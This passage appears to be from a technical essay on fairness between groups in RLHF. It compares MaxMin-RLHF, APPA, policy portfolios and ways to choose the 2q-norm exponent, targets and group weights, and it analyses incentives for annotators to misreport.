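Most experiments on fairness between groups have tested the extreme case of protecting the group with the lowest reward. MaxMin-RLHF, introduced by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains the policy to maximise the lowest expected group reward, minus the KL penalty. This is the 2q-norm's limit as q goes to infinity if each group's reward is its only objective and all groups share one target above every attainable reward.

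*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, also from 2024, describes a way to optimize for the worst-off group without training reward models. The method learns directly from comparisons and keeps adding weight to groups with high accumulated losses. The researchers used it to align Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the loss of the worst-off country and made the model's judgments of that country's preferences more accurate. The group with the highest loss might not be the one with the largest shortfall, because loss measures how well the model fits a group's recorded choices, while shortfall measures distance from what the group demands.

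Protecting the worst-off group is harder when there is little data about it. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated a small MaxMin-RLHF experiment on film reviews in which the majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, and they came close to the majority's only when that share was about 20%.

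The minority group's size affects the quality of its reward model, but not the max-min goal, which contains no group weights. In theory, the upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. A minority that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons therefore has a bound ten times as large as it would if all 10,000 were informative about its preferences.

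As a remedy, Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning a common set of features from everyone's comparisons and only a short list of weights for each group. They tested this on film reviews, mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. For the first two, they simulated groups whose true preferences they knew. On the film reviews, the majority now wanted concise text, and the minority gave 70% of its weight to positivity and 30% to concision. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly answers that proceed through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score on these two tasks.

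| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| training on the true rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

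Sharing features helped on the review task at every reported minority share of the data, and it helped most at 1%. On the mathematics task, it helped up to a share of 10% but was worse than separate reward models at 15% and 20%, plausibly because a minority with enough data of its own gains less from the majority's. The mathematics results are also erratic. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did better with 1% of the data than with 5%, which its lack of data cannot explain.

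Even the better method scored well below training on the true rewards. Giving the worst-off group complete priority can therefore still lead to poor results for that group if the developer misjudges what the group wants.

The 2q-norm partly avoids this problem because Xiong and Singh's groups share the same reward functions. At p = 1, each group adds up these shared rewards with its own weights, much as in Mukherjee and colleagues' model. The main difference is that Mukherjee and colleagues' method discovers the shared features, while Xiong and Singh use named objectives such as helpfulness. Sharing reward functions doesn't help if a minority cares about something that no objective measures.

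Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how much data a developer needs to identify the worst-off group correctly. In their bound, the requirement grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly that group differs from the others. When Δ is small, halving it multiplies the required data by about 16.

Such mistakes do less harm when q is finite. Suppose two groups of equal weight have shortfalls of 0.50 and 0.49. Under the max-min rule, only the first group influences training, and a small estimation error can transfer all the influence to the second. At q = 2, the first group has 6% more influence than the second, so confusing them changes little. At q = 12, it has 59% more. The experiments did not include intermediate exponents, but the harm they found from such mistakes should grow with q.

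### Between the average and the minimum

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence for a moderate exponent. It compares training on the average of the groups' rewards, training on the minimum, and training with weights that change as groups fall behind. The groups were countries in an international opinion survey and demographic groups in an American one. Three models with 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters learned to predict how strongly each group supports the possible answers, or how it would rank them.

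A separate model estimated each group's opinions from its survey data and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The groups kept their data private and sent only scores to the server that trained the shared model. The table shows results on the ranking task. Each cell gives the average over groups, then the score of the worst-off group.

| Survey and model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | APPA |
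|---|---|---|---|
| International, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| International, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| International, Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| American, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| American, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| American, Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

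Training on the minimum helped the worst-off group in all six rows, by 0.003 to 0.061 compared with training on the average. The effect on the average varied widely. On the international survey, Llama's worst-off group gained 0.014 while the average fell by 0.075. Gemma's worst-off group gained 0.061 with no fall in the average.

On the other task, predicting the strength of support, training on the minimum, which is meant to help the worst-off group, sometimes gave that group a slightly lower score than training on the average did. The difference was 0.004 for Gemma and 0.001 for Llama on the international survey, and 0.013 for Llama on the American survey.

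One possible reason is the order of the calculations. Srewa and colleagues combine group scores separately for each question during training, but they report the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. Training on the minimum for each question can therefore reject a model that favours different groups on different questions, even if that model would give every group a higher average. The 2q-norm avoids this mismatch because it measures shortfalls from average rewards.

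APPA also bases its weights on averages. After each step, it updates a running average h of each group's score and sets that group's weight in proportion to exp((1 − h)/0.1), so a group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. With many groups, the combined reward is close to a sum with these weights. The method switches to a plain average once the groups' scores are nearly equal.

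This rule can be translated approximately into an exponent. Treat 1 as every group's target, so that the shortfall is d = 1 − h. A small increase of δ in the shortfall raises a group's weight by about 10δ as a proportion under APPA. Under the 2q-norm, the group's pull is proportional to d^(2q−1) and rises by about (2q − 1)δ/d. The two rates are equal when

q = (1 + 10d) / 2

APPA's scores were around 0.85 on the support-prediction task, which corresponds to q = 1.25, and typically about 0.5 on the ranking task, which corresponds to q = 3. APPA therefore behaves like a 2q-norm with a modest exponent that falls as the groups get closer to their targets.

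On the ranking task, compared with training on the minimum, APPA gave the worst-off group a higher score in four of six comparisons and produced a higher average score in all six. Compared with training on the average, it raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28%, for Gemma on the international survey. Results on the other task were mostly similar. The clear exception was Qwen on the American survey, where training on the minimum gave an average of 0.823 and APPA gave 0.780.

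Part of APPA's advantage must come from easier training, so these results support moderate exponents less strongly than they seem to. A policy that maximised the average reward would by definition have the highest average, yet APPA had a higher average than the policies trained on that goal in five of the six rows. Small differences between training and test questions could explain some of this, but the gaps are as large as 0.042, so the policies trained on the average had probably not reached their optimum. The theory of q concerns the best policy for each exponent, so it does not predict which goal will lead to the most progress in a fixed amount of training.

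Training that favoured the worst-off group also did not always improve on the initial fine-tuning alone. On the American ranking task, the worst-off group's score for Gemma was 0.318 after the initial fine-tuning and at most 0.315 after any of the three later methods. For Qwen, it was 0.239 before and at most 0.237 after.

Srewa and colleagues kept the constant in APPA's weights at 0.1 in all their experiments. A smaller constant would concentrate the weight on the groups that lag furthest behind, much as a higher q does. Varying it would show whether the worst-off group keeps gaining as its weight increases, and how much the other groups lose.

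## How to choose the exponents, targets and weights

With N groups and m objectives, the 2q-norm rule has N(m + 2) free parameters. Each group needs m − 1 objective weights (the last one follows from the others), an exponent p and a threshold c. The developer adds N − 1 group weights and q. Five groups that judge three objectives need 25 parameters. Objective weights and thresholds describe what people want, so data can inform them directly. The exponent q determines whose wants prevail when they conflict, and data can only show what each value of q would lead to and what people think of it.

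### A few policies that cover every exponent

Kim and colleagues compute a small set of policies, called a portfolio, and let decision-makers compare them instead of choosing one exponent in advance. They combine stakeholders' rewards with a power mean, whose exponent p controls fairness as q does in the 2q-norm, except that lower values of p are more egalitarian. A portfolio covers every p up to 1 if, for each such p, at least one of its policies reaches a fraction f of the highest attainable power mean.

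1. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/f) and find the best policy there. With 12 stakeholders and f = 0.9, p₀ is about −24. At this exponent and below, the minimum is at least f times the power mean, so the same policy also covers every lower exponent.
2. Search for a higher exponent up to which this policy is still good enough, by repeatedly halving the interval between the current exponent and 1. A power mean never falls as p rises, so checking the ends of an interval is enough to cover everything between them.
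3. Find the best policy at the new exponent, add it to the portfolio, and repeat until the search reaches p = 1.

The portfolio stays small because each new policy requires the highest attainable power mean to have risen by a factor of at least 1/√f. If all rewards lie between L and U, with L > 0, this mean can rise by a factor of at most κ = U/L in total, so the portfolio has at most 1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/f) policies. For rewards between 0.1 and 1, the limit is 44 policies at f = 0.9 and 21 at f = 0.8, however many stakeholders there are.

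Kim and colleagues tested the method in three domains. In a simulated disaster, an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods. In a health programme run by the Indian organisation ARMMAN, a policy decides which mothers receive calls from health workers each week. In a simulated city, a taxi driver serves four routes. The table shows the share of the optimum that each portfolio reached at its worst exponent. The last column gives the result of a version that uses less computation. It runs one optimisation per policy and always splits the interval that looks worst covered.

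| Domain | Policies | Main algorithm | Optimisations it needed | Randomly chosen exponents | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 43 | 0.888 | 0.921 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.941 | 0.938 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

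Two to four policies were enough for most purposes, far fewer than the bound allows. But in every domain the algorithm picked from a finite set of policies trained beforehand, so a share of 1.000 means matching the best of that set. Training also adds noise. For example, an eight-policy taxi portfolio reached 0.87, less than the three-policy one.

The bound does not apply directly to q because it depends on the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest. The same ratio for shortfalls would be infinite if a group's shortfall were zero. The limits on the 2q-norm score in terms of the largest shortfall can avoid this problem. D*(q) denotes the lowest attainable score at q, and g denotes the tolerated factor above it, such as 1.1.

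1. If some policy satisfies every group, it scores zero at every q, and the portfolio needs only that policy. Otherwise D*(q) is above zero at every q.
2. D*(q) rises with q, but its limit is at most ζ_min^(−1/2) times D*(1), where ζ_min is the smallest group weight.
3. A policy never scores higher at a lower exponent. The best policy for q is therefore within the factor g at every lower exponent where the lowest attainable score is at least D*(q)/g.
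4. Starting from q = 1 and moving up in steps that multiply D* by g, the developer needs at most ln(1/ζ_min) / (2 ln g) policies, rounded up.

If the smallest weight is 0.1, then for every q at least one of 13 policies scores within 10% of the minimum, and six policies are enough to come within 25%. These numbers no longer depend on the range of the rewards. In Example 1, with a 90% majority and a 10% minority, the policy for q = 2 alone scores at most 35% above the minimum at every q.

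Policies with similar scores can give a group very different rewards. At q = 1, that policy scores 25% above the minimum but gives the minority a reward of 0.325 instead of 0.1. People choosing from a portfolio should therefore see each group's rewards as well as the scores.

### Inferring an exponent from judgments

A developer can also ask people which trade-offs they accept and infer q from their answers. If a person with equal concern for two groups prefers shortfalls of (0.45, 0.45) to (0.2, 0.6), q must be above about 1.03 under the 2q-norm. If the same person prefers (0.2, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), q must also be below about 1.85, and further well-chosen comparisons narrow the range.

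*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies this inference for power means with any exponent. Its method takes lists of utilities and a decision-maker's judgments of them, which are either numerical ratings of each list or choices between two lists. It tries a grid of exponents, fits the weights at each one by gradient descent, and keeps the exponent and weights that best match the judgments. The next table shows how the number of judgments needed for accurate predictions grows with the number of people or groups, N.

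| Type of judgment | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| numerical ratings | does not grow with N | N log N |
| comparisons | log N | N log N |

If a share ρ of the comparisons is wrong at random, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 for 25% errors and 25 for 40%. These results describe growth rates and are poor guides to actual sample sizes. With 18 people and known weights, the theorem for error-free comparisons, taken literally, requires about 4 million comparisons to guarantee predictions within ten percentage points of the best possible.

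The tests used data from an American non-profit that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had modelled how 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff valued each possible destination. Pardeshi and colleagues chose an exponent and weights, generated noisy judgments from them, and checked whether the method recovered them. When the judgments were numerical ratings, the estimated exponent came close to the true value of 2.72 as noise fell and data grew. When they were comparisons and the true exponent was −1.62, the method recovered the weights well but the exponent less reliably, possibly because changing a negative exponent alters few choices. Estimates were steadier in a run with an exponent of 1.62, which is mildly encouraging for q because the exponent on shortfalls, 2q, is always positive. But the simulated judges followed a power mean by construction, so the tests cannot show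 whether real judges do.

In later work, *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, two of the same researchers and a colleague (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) maximise an already chosen welfare function while learning how much each person benefits from a resource. Their method also gives bounds on the welfare achieved that hold no matter when a developer checks them, which would help developers monitor a rule after they adopt it.

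*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) poses the inverse problem of working out which welfare function an existing policy maximises. For the 2q-norm, the inferred q depends on the targets. If a model in Example 1 gives the majority 0.75 and the minority 0.25, q is 1.5 when both groups have a target of 1, but falls to about 1.18 when the minority's target is 1.5.

Surveys of the public have the same dependence. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people in the UK how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The median value of a rise from 9 to 10 was 49, with a rise from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. Their estimate of inequality aversion, 0.48, corresponds to a power mean of life satisfaction with an exponent of 0.52.

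This exponent applies to levels, so a developer cannot convert it directly into q. With a target of 10 and q = 1, raising someone from 2 to 3 reduces the squared shortfall from 64 to 49, while raising someone from 9 to 10 reduces it from 1 to 0. The first gain counts 15 times as much as the second, although the median respondents valued it only about twice as much. Matching their ratio at q = 1 would require a target of about 16, but the scale ends at 10. If the target is at the top of the scale, even the lowest permitted q can therefore give a more egalitarian weighting than the public's.

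Estimated aversion also varies with how well people understand the question and how it is asked. It was −0.10 among people who said the question made no sense to them, and 0.61 to 0.68 among those who understood it best. Layard and Oparina compare their result with an experiment that used gambles. On a scale where a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a rise from 8 to 10 was worth between about 2 and 12 in that experiment, but more than 50 in their own study.

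Fitting a formula to such answers also assumes that people hold stable views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that judgments about AI responses were systematically inconsistent in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer should at least repeat some questions before treating an estimated exponent as evidence of a person's considered view.

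### Estimating the objective weights

Xiong and Singh estimate a group's objective weights from what its members notice. Each group sees two responses, names the objective on which they differ most, and says which response is better on that objective. The model assumes that

P(group names objective i) ∝ exp(αᵢ · |rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂)|)

A group is more likely to name an objective if the rewards differ more on it or if the group gives it more weight. The developer then finds the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. The preprint's formula adds the probabilities, apparently by mistake, where maximum likelihood requires adding their logarithms. If 60% of answers named helpfulness and the rewards always differed by the same amount, the formula as written would give all the weight to helpfulness.

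Even with the logarithms restored, the estimate still depends heavily on the units of reward. The table gives the estimated weight on helpfulness when helpfulness and harmlessness always differ by the same amount.

| Share of answers naming helpfulness | Both rewards differ by 1 | Both rewards differ by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.85 |

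In the first column, a group that names helpfulness 80% of the time appears not to care about harmlessness at all. The second column uses the same answers but doubles the units of both rewards. The formula has no parameter for how consistently people answer, so a careless group looks as if it weights the objectives equally. Adding one would help, but the developer would then need other evidence to separate consistency from weight.

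Sampling error is a smaller problem. If 60% of answers name helpfulness and the reward differences are 1, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.10 with 100 answers and about 0.03 with 1,000. Each objective also needs some pairs of responses that differ on it, because people cannot reveal how much they care about humour if the responses in every pair are equally humorous. Xiong and Singh's theorems assume that the best policy's responses and the starting model's differ on average by at least γ on each objective, and the error bound is proportional to 1/γ.

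The model also equates how readily people notice a difference with how much it matters to them. Someone may name a large difference in humour because it is easy to notice, yet be unwilling to give up any safety for more humour. These answers also don't determine the group's exponent p or its threshold c. Xiong and Singh suggest learning p from data as well, and either asking people for c or tuning it.

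Asking people to make trade-offs directly avoids the reliance on noticing. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) elicits a list of weights from each stakeholder in decisions about donor hearts, scales each list to length 1, and averages them. Maximising the resulting weighted sum maximises the stakeholders' average utility. The scaling affects the result slightly. If one person cares only about the first of two objectives and another cares equally about both, the average puts 71% of the weight on the first objective, compared with 75% if each list were scaled to sum to 1. Averaging also treats everyone as a single group, so q has no effect.

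### Targets and the reward for exaggeration

A group that states its own target can gain by overstating it, and q changes who gains most. In Example 1, the minority's reward is proportional to its target. The table shows the effect of the minority raising its target from 1 to 1.5 while the majority's stays at 1. In the last column, the developer divides each group's shortfall by its target.

| Rule | Minority's reward, target 1 | Target 1.5 | Target 1.5, shortfalls divided by targets |
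|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| q = 2 | 0.325 | 0.487 | 0.328 |
| q to infinity | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.600 |

The same exaggeration gains the minority 0.05 at q = 1 and 0.25 as q goes to infinity. To take the whole reward, the minority would have to claim a target of 10 at q = 1, about 3.1 at q = 2, and 2 in the limit.

The majority's incentive to exaggerate falls as q rises. For each point it adds to its own target, it gains 0.9 at q = 1, until it has the whole reward, and 0.5 as q goes to infinity. A higher q therefore shifts the benefit of exaggeration from the majority to the minority. If both groups claim 1.5, however, the minority gets nothing at q = 1 and 0.149 at q = 2, less than half of what it would get if both were honest. So at any finite q, a minority that exaggerates may end up worse off if the majority responds by exaggerating too.

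Dividing by the target works well at q = 2, where a group gains almost nothing by exaggerating its target. At q = 1, it gives the minority an incentive to understate its target instead. The minority does best by claiming a target of 1/3, which raises its reward from 0.100 to 0.167, because the same absolute gap is a larger fraction of a smaller target.

If the developer sets a common target, groups can't inflate their own, but this ignores real differences in what groups need. Another option is to use each group's best attainable result as its target, as compromise programming does. Groups would again have no target to inflate, though they could still misreport their weights. This option disadvantages groups that are harder to help, such as group B in Example 2.

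Misreporting is also a problem for other methods. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF and the welfare-maximising method of Zhong and colleagues both give people reasons to misreport. In the worst case, one dishonest person can reduce average welfare almost to zero under the second method by overstating a preference about something that matters to nobody.

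They also prove that if a method always makes honest reporting the best strategy for each of k people, then in some cases it achieves at most 1/k of the attainable average welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and both can turn out badly for everyone else.

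Choosing the person at random does not solve this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that such a lottery can lose almost all attainable welfare when people disagree strongly on one matter and agree mildly on another, because whoever is drawn pursues the disputed matter and neglects the shared one. The loss is smaller on the quarter-circle frontier used earlier to compare weighted sums, where drawing a group in proportion to its size gives average rewards of 0.90 and 0.10, while the 2q-norm at q = 1 gives 0.89 and 0.46.

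As a remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues learn each person's reward function and take the median of each coefficient, which one extreme report can hardly move. Their guarantee holds only if the available policies can vary every feature of the responses independently. If the features are Xiong and Singh's objectives, which no group weights negatively, then under that condition one policy would maximise all of them at once and the groups would not disagree. The guarantee therefore does not cover the cases where the choice of q matters.

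Another option is to charge each group for the loss that its presence causes the others, as Sun, Chen and colleagues do in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024). In Example 1 under the plain average, the majority takes the whole reward and would pay 0.1, which is the minority's loss weighted by the minority's size. Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama 2 7B with one group that wanted harmlessness and another that wanted humour. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its difference from the other group, but the charge outweighed this gain in every case they tested.

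This scheme requires the training goal to be a sum of what the groups value, and Sun and colleagues note that it does not extend to Nash welfare or to MaxMin-RLHF. The 2q-th power of Xiong and Singh's score is also a sum over groups, but the charges would make honesty the best strategy only if a group's willingness to pay happened to grow with the 2q-th power of its shortfall, and the developer chooses q without regard to willingness to pay. Charging for influence is also poorly suited to protecting the worst-off group, which may have the least money.

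*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists strategic annotators as an unsolved problem. Its possible defences include voting rules that are harder to manipulate and feedback that records more than a choice between two responses. Until one of these defences works for thresholds, a moderate q with targets set by someone other than the groups looks safer than a high q with targets the groups choose themselves.

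### Drawing the groups and weighting them

Group boundaries can matter as much as targets. Suppose the majority in Example 1 includes a subgroup, 1% of the population, that wants a reward of 1.5 while the rest of the majority wants 1. The developer can merge the subgroup with the rest of the majority, giving them an average target of about 1.006, or treat it as a separate group with a weight of 0.01. The minority's weight and target stay the same either way. The table shows the minority's reward in each case.

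| Rule | Subgroup merged | Subgroup separate |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| q = 2 | 0.321 | 0.312 |
| q = 3 | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| q = 10 | 0.468 | 0.295 |
| q to infinity | 0.497 | 0.250 |

At q = 1, splitting a group in two makes no difference, because each group's pull is its weight times its shortfall, and the pulls of the two parts add up to the pull of the whole. As q goes to infinity, only the largest shortfall counts, and treating one person in a hundred as a separate group halves the minority's reward. Raising q from 3 to 10 helps the minority if this subgroup is merged but hurts it if the subgroup is separate.

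Merging groups can also produce a best policy that gives the minority nothing at any q. This happens in Example 1 if the developer treats everyone as one group with p = 1, averaged weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a target of 1. With separate groups, the minority would get 0.1 at q = 1 and 0.5 as q goes to infinity. A developer should therefore test several plausible groupings before choosing a high exponent, and check whether the policy changes.

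As q rises, group weights matter less and group boundaries matter more. If the minority persuades the developer that it makes up 20% of the population instead of 10%, its reward rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at q = 1 and from 0.325 to 0.386 at q = 2, but stays at 0.5 as q goes to infinity. A high q therefore protects against inflated head counts but leaves the rule more exposed to inflated targets and contrived subgroups. Population shares are the natural weights if the aim is to count people equally. If every group gets the same weight instead, splitting a group in two doubles its influence at q = 1.

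### Fixing q in advance or offering a choice

Once the groups and targets are known, choosing q means choosing the result. Any split in Example 1 that gives the majority between 0.5 and 0.9 is optimal for some exponent, so a developer who picks q last can justify whichever of these splits it prefers. A vote at that stage would choose q = 1 by nine to one, because everyone in the majority does best there, while the minority does best as q goes to infinity. This is the strongest reason to publish q before training. The developer should also publish the targets, groups and reward scales, because it could otherwise change them to offset the published q.

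People could also choose q before they know which group they will belong to, but this would not necessarily favour a high exponent. Someone with a 90% chance of being in the majority expects a reward of 0.82 at q = 1 and 0.50 in the limit of large q, so they would have to be strongly risk-averse to prefer a high exponent. People's attitudes to their own risk may also understate their concern for others. In the gamble study *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives.

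The rules for collecting feedback also need to be fixed in advance. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, simulated an organiser who decides which people judge which items, using past answers to predict who will give high or low ratings. Everyone answers honestly, each person does the same amount of work, and any group quotas are met. When people rated hazards in road videos, this raised a trained model's average score by 3.6 points out of 100 or lowered it by 3.5, depending on the organiser's aim. In tests on chatbot safety, the share of responses flagged as unsafe rose by between 5 and 63 percentage points, though one of the four estimates was compatible with no effect. Fixing some of the assignments by a public rule that ignored past answers narrowed the gap between the two video models. The same manipulation could presumably shift estimated objective weights, since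 those also depend on who judges which responses.

The argument against fixing q early is that nobody yet knows how much one group will lose to help another. In Example 2, the group that is harder to help gains only a third of what the other group loses. People might support protecting the worst-off group in principle but reject that trade-off. A portfolio lets them see the rewards before choosing q, which matters because few people can judge an exponent in the abstract. MOPO can produce such a portfolio with fairly little computation.

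A developer can combine the two approaches. Before training, it would publish the groups, the targets and a short list of exponents, such as 1, 2 and 5, and name the body that will choose among the resulting policies. That body would then see every group's rewards under each policy. It should need more than a simple majority to decide, because otherwise the vote will favour q = 1 whenever one group is large enough.

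If the developer can deploy several models at once, users may not need to agree on one. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proposes valuing a set of options by how much each person gets from their favourite. By that measure, offering both extreme policies in Example 1 gives everyone a reward of 1, which no single policy can do. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring a model to each user can narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe. Separate models also work only if each answer affects no one but the person who asked for it. For example, if one group wants fewer refusals and another fears what strangers will do with the answers, giving the second group a cautious model does not protect them.
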